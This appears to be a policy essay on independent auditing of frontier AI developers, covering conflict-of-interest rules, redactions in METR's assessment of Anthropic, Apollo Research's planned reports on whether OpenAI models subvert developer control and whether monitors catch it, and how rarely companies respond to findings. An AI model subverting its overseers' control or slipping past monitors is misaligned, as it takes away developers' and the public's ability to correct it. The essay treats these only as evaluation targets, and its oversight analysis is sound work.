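The White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for outside auditors or evaluators but, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but he is right that the accord leaves these points undefined.

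Desai also describes a conflict that the ownership and payment rules could easily miss. A firm that helps design a company's safety controls and later assesses them is judging its own work, even if it owns no shares and its fee does not depend on the result. The open letter's ban on other significant business would usually prevent this. The FRONTIER Act's ban on financial interests might not, although later regulations could. Asking evaluators directly whether they helped build what they are testing would show whether this conflict exists.

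Some states are acting before Congress does. Illinois lawmakers passed a bill in May 2026 that would require an outside auditor to check the leading developers' safety plans every year, according to AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Requires Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Labs*. The bill passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and the governor said he would sign it. A federal law could still limit such efforts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that an earlier federal draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, included a clause overriding some state rules for three years.

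A company that must undergo an audit may still be able to pick a friendly evaluator. To address this, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Of all the US proposals, it comes closest to the arrangement that improved pollution audits in Gujarat. But a clearinghouse would be a much weaker reform without the random assignment and repeat checks used in that trial.

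Brundage and colleagues instead grade the audit itself. Their four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited time, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should remain reliable even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. According to RockCyber, they think that every frontier system should get at least AAL-1 now and that the leading developers should aim for AAL-2 soon, but that the two higher levels are not yet feasible.

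The levels mainly measure how thorough an audit was. Thoroughness probably affects how many failures are missed more than most rules about shareholdings do, because an auditor can't report what it never saw. But a thorough audit can still leave out doubtful findings, so a level can't replace a conflict policy. Publishing both the level and the policy would let readers judge separately how independent an evaluator was and how deeply it examined the system.

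### Which ties the rules leave out

These rules are about people and organisations. The AI models that do much of the grading don't appear in the open letter's conditions, Transluce's policy, the FRONTIER Act's requirements for auditors and verifiers, or the parts of AEF-1 that Bak-Coleman discusses. A non-profit with no shares, no fees and no former company staff could meet all of these conditions and still use one OpenAI model to grade another.

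Rules on conflicts of interest understandably omit judge models that are related to the model being evaluated, because the rules come from fields where people make the judgements. But the evidence for bias in related judges is more direct than the evidence for bias in former employees. Researchers have measured how often a model passes the failures of related models, but nobody has measured how often evaluators pass the failures of a company they once worked for.

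Transluce's policy covers the problem partly by accident. It requires its researchers to disclose free computing credits and similar gifts in any publication that uses them. If OpenAI gave Transluce free use of a model and Transluce used it to read transcripts from OpenAI's agents, readers would learn about the gift and could work out that the model and the agents came from the same company. If Transluce paid for the model, the policy would not require it to tell them.

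A rule could require evaluators to name every model that graded, summarised or searched the results, and to state whether each one belongs to the same family as the system under test or, as far as they know, shares training data with it. The FRONTIER Act already requires applicants for a verifier's licence to describe their technologies and methods, so officials could ask for this without a new law. The rule would also fit in technical guidance for third-party evaluators, such as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

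A ban on related judges would be harder to justify. An evaluator might have to give up its most accurate judge, and a developer may refuse to let the evaluator send its confidential transcripts to a competitor's model. A better rule would allow a related judge if people or an unrelated model recheck a sample of the answers it passed and the evaluator publishes how many faults they found.

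## What happens to a finding after it is made

An evaluator can meet every rule on independence and find a serious fault, yet protect nobody if the company keeps the finding secret or ignores it. Publishing the finding helps some users, such as a hospital that reads about a fault in a medical model and stops using it. But most users never read evaluation reports, and an ignored fault harms them as much as an undiscovered one. *Audit Cards* (2025), a paper on putting AI evaluations in context, argues that audits work only if the underlying tests are rigorous and their results inform decisions.

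### Review and redaction

An evaluator first decides which findings to write up, and may leave out some doubtful ones to stay on good terms with the company. The company then usually reads the draft, and can legitimately correct an outsider's misunderstanding of how the system works. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to their October review after feedback from Anthropic, and they state that none of their conclusions changed.

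Readers have to take such statements on trust unless they can compare the texts. In March, METR (2026) published its reviews of two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. An evaluator could do the same for the draft it sends to a company and the text it publishes, at least where the changes don't involve secrets.

What a company may remove, and what the evaluator may say about it, varies from one agreement to the next.

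| Assessment | What the company may remove or ask to remove | What the evaluator may tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report | Any part, or the whole review | METR disclosed that Anthropic had this right and redacted nothing |
| METR's November 2026 assessment of research at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it |
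| Apollo Research's coming reports on OpenAI | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm what its staff said |

A veto is the most dangerous of these rights because it can hide that an evaluation took place. METR's earlier pilot had a similar weakness, since companies could leave it silently. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analyses of METR's embedded team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). But almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public, so a right to redact non-public information can still leave readers with little more than a verdict.

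### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

In its November assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Between 12 August and 29 October, a small team studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

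Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A rate 1.3 times or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the increase to AI assistance.

METR could state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers about the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

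Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that its evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. In this case, the public received the conclusions but little of the evidence.

Faster research matters here because METR used the same investigation to question whether Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, as Brinsa recounts, was less definite and put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

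Neither version was false, but the public one reported a very close call as a plain no, and gave readers little reason to ask whether the company had passed the threshold.

### What a reader can infer

The unredacted evidence supports a much weaker conclusion than METR's. Most of it comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 that accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

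A sceptic with only these figures could reasonably think that progress had barely accelerated. METR's judgement also rests on evidence that readers can't see, and METR accepts that this leaves them relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Readers can infer that most of an outside team that saw the evidence thought a large acceleration likely, and that Anthropic let the team say so, but they can't check whether the hidden evidence justifies narrowing "somewhere between 1.1 and 2.9" to "about 2".

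Readers also can't infer that the hidden evidence is more alarming than the rest. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR to be implying that there is a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make. That may be right, but METR also said that much of the redacted material was open to several interpretations.

A simple example shows how little a redaction reveals. Suppose that one in five pieces of evidence is unfavourable to the company, which redacts 80% of the unfavourable pieces and 60% of the others. Then:

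unfavourable share of redacted evidence = (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 25%

A reader who sees a blacked-out passage should therefore raise the chance that it was unfavourable only from 20% to 25%. The effect on the published evidence is larger, because only 11% of it would be unfavourable, about half the true share. A reader who relied on it would think too well of the company. An evaluator can prevent this mistake by stating a conclusion based on everything it saw, as METR did.

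Redaction does more damage when an evaluator concludes that something is absent, because that conclusion is only as convincing as the search behind it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of various bottlenecks. Without that analysis, outside experts can't point out a bottleneck that METR overlooked or measured badly.

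Hidden evidence also slows the development of better methods. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity before METR published the assessment, argued that nobody can develop safety standards while they have to rely on opaque judgement. The field has no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and researchers will find it harder to improve on METR's approach if they can't see how METR weighed its evidence.

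### Whether someone else could check in confidence

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. Details of how it speeds up research could help its competitors do the same, and faster AI progress is part of the danger that METR was assessing. But this is a stronger reason not to publish the details than to withhold them from a reader who would have to keep them secret.

A British House of Commons committee is now testing that distinction. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the assessment on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December to give the committee the unredacted report. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing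 that a committee can't judge the risks to the country without the evidence.

Anthropic agrees with METR, but this only modestly supports the finding. The company has seen the evidence and had some reason to dispute an uncomfortable result, but it might also be happy for investors to hear that its research is accelerating.

Members of Parliament may lack the expertise to spot an error in METR's reasoning, and every additional reader makes a leak more likely. A second evaluator, bound by the same secrecy as METR, would probably find more errors. It could read the full version and publish only whether it reached the same conclusions and, if not, which ones it disputed. In the United States, Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would take the decision away from the company.

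### Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI

Apollo Research will publish two reports from its pilot at OpenAI. One will cover whether training encouraged models to subvert their developer's control, and the other will cover OpenAI's tests, its internal use of models and whether anyone would detect subversion. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

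This rules out an openly self-serving redaction, but a disguised one is harder to rule out, because evidence that a safeguard fails nearly always includes details of how it works. If Apollo found that OpenAI's monitors ignored a certain kind of message, OpenAI could reasonably object to publishing which kind, since attackers could use that information. Apollo might then publish only that the monitoring has an important gap. That would warn the public, but another company with the same gap wouldn't learn where to look.

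The rule is stricter for what OpenAI's employees say. Apollo can publish information based on conversations with them only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. There is a good case for some such rule, because staff can be wrong about their own company. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated the overall speed-up at about 2 times.

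But the rule also gives the company a say over evidence that an evaluator may be able to get only from staff. Suppose an engineer mentions that somebody switched off a safeguard for a month, and the logs from that month no longer exist. Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation to report it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing but probably not what it was.

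### How often companies visibly respond

After an evaluator publishes a finding, the company still has to act on it. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for evidence that companies do. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and split them into separate findings.

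The researchers classified a finding as adverse if it was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and might pose a credible safety hazard under the leading developers' public safety frameworks. For each adverse finding that met criteria for significant risk they had set in advance, they looked for a specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding.

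| What the researchers counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 18.8% of all findings |
| Adverse findings with significant risk | 179 | 84.8% of adverse findings |
| Significant-risk findings with no qualifying response | 154 | 86.0% of significant-risk findings |
| Adverse findings with documented policy uptake | 40 | 19.0% of adverse findings |
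| Adverse findings that led to binding policy action | 1 | 0.5% of adverse findings |

The 909 findings outside the adverse group may still include worrying results. A worrying result about AI models in general would not count as adverse, because it concerns no identifiable model or developer. A medical model's failure to send certain patients to hospital would probably not count either, because the developers' frameworks mostly deal with catastrophes. The figures therefore describe how companies respond to dangers they have promised to take seriously.

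### Fixes that nobody announces

The obvious objection is that a company may fix a fault without saying so, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. The study measures visible responses:

visible response rate = share of findings acted on × share of those actions that the company publishes and credits

The visible rate was 25 out of 179, or 14%. If companies publish and credit every action, they act on 14% of significant findings. If they publish and credit one action in five, they act on 70%. We can't tell from the visible rate which is closer to the truth.

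Companies have several reasons to keep quiet. Describing a new filter can help people bypass it, and admitting that the old one failed may help someone who sues. A company may also have found the fault itself and see no reason to credit anyone else. Some findings will have been wrong, or will have concerned a model the company was about to replace. The newest reports date from August 2026, three months before the study appeared, which left little time to retrain a model.

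The true rate of successful repairs could also be lower than the figures suggest, because a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work. The Belfer Center researchers claim only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses.

Fixes are more useful when they are disclosed, even if undisclosed fixes are common. Without knowing about a fix, a hospital can't rely on it and an evaluator can't test whether it worked.

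Retesting would replace much of this guesswork. An evaluator could keep the cases a model failed and run them on the next version, along with new cases of the same kind in case the company had trained on the old ones. This would show whether the fault was gone, but not why. To find out whether reporting made the difference, the evaluator could report a random half of its minor findings to the company immediately and hold back the rest until it had tested the next version. If the reported faults disappeared more often than the others, reporting had helped. The evaluator should not hold back any fault that could seriously hurt someone.

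### The power to demand an answer

The Belfer Center study also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently. These mechanisms range from a duty to reply, at the weakest, to a power to order changes.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates aviation accidents in the United States but can't order anyone to make changes. When it sends a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary may refuse it, but federal law requires a written reply within 90 days, with reasons for any refusal.

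Medicines regulators have more power. If the US Food and Drug Administration learns of a serious new risk from a drug already on sale and thinks the label should mention it, the manufacturer generally has 30 days to propose new wording or explain why none is needed. If the agency isn't convinced by the explanation, it can order the change.

Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American inspectors who criticise an audit firm's quality controls keep that criticism out of the public report if the firm fixes the problem to their satisfaction within 12 months. If it doesn't, they can publish. An AI company and its evaluator could agree to redact evidence of a weak safeguard on similar terms. The company would get time to repair the safeguard in private, and the evaluator could publish the details if the company missed the deadline. This arrangement wouldn't suit the trade secrets in METR's assessment,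 because they aren't faults to be repaired.

An independent evaluator without any of these powers can still reduce the number of failures that reach users. METR's questions in 2025 led Anthropic to correct its account of how it had trained Claude Opus 4, and the review exercise contributed to changes in training. METR could not compel either. But a developer gives up much less by correcting a document than by delaying a release. In the Gujarat trial, more honest audits probably reduced pollution partly because the regulator could punish the worst polluters.

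An invented example illustrates how much the company's response could matter. A system has 100 faults, an evaluator finds and publishes 50 of them, and the company fixes 30% of those, or 15. A more independent evaluator that published 60 would raise the number fixed to 18. With the original evaluator, a duty to respond that doubled the company's fix rate to 60% would raise it to 30. Without the duty, an evaluator would have to find and publish all 100 faults to get 30 fixed.

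A duty to reply might not have anything like that effect, because a company can answer every finding with a polite refusal. Still, if the refusal includes reasons, the evaluator can check them and customers can weigh them. Companies and evaluators could also adopt the duty by contract, without waiting for a law. The company would promise to state by a fixed date what it had changed in response to each adverse finding, or why it had changed nothing, and the evaluator would retest. But a company that disliked the results could decline to renew the contract.

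More power would also put more pressure on evaluators. A company has little reason to pressure an evaluator it can safely ignore. If an adverse finding could delay a release worth billions of dollars, the company would gain much more by choosing a lenient evaluator, disputing every doubtful result or hiring away the most persistent investigator. In Gujarat, where the regulator could impose heavy penalties, auditors whom the factories chose and paid often underreported pollution. So if AI evaluators gain the power to demand changes while companies still choose and pay them, they could report fewer faults than they do now.
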